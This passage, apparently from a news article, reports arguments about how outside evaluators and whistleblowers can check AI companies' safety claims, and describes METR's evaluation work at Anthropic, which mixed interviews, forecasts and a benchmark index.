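Cotra goes further and argues that most of what companies now say about safety is too vague to verify. On this view, outside evaluators should spend less time confirming companies' claims and more time working as scientists do, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence. Employees and whistleblowers can point out problems that nobody thought to measure. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Such open-ended investigations are less likely to drift towards easy measurements, but they are harder for others to repeat. METR's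 work at Anthropic combined interviews, internal forecasts and judgement. It also included a benchmark index, which was the easiest part to check, but METR found other evidence more informative.
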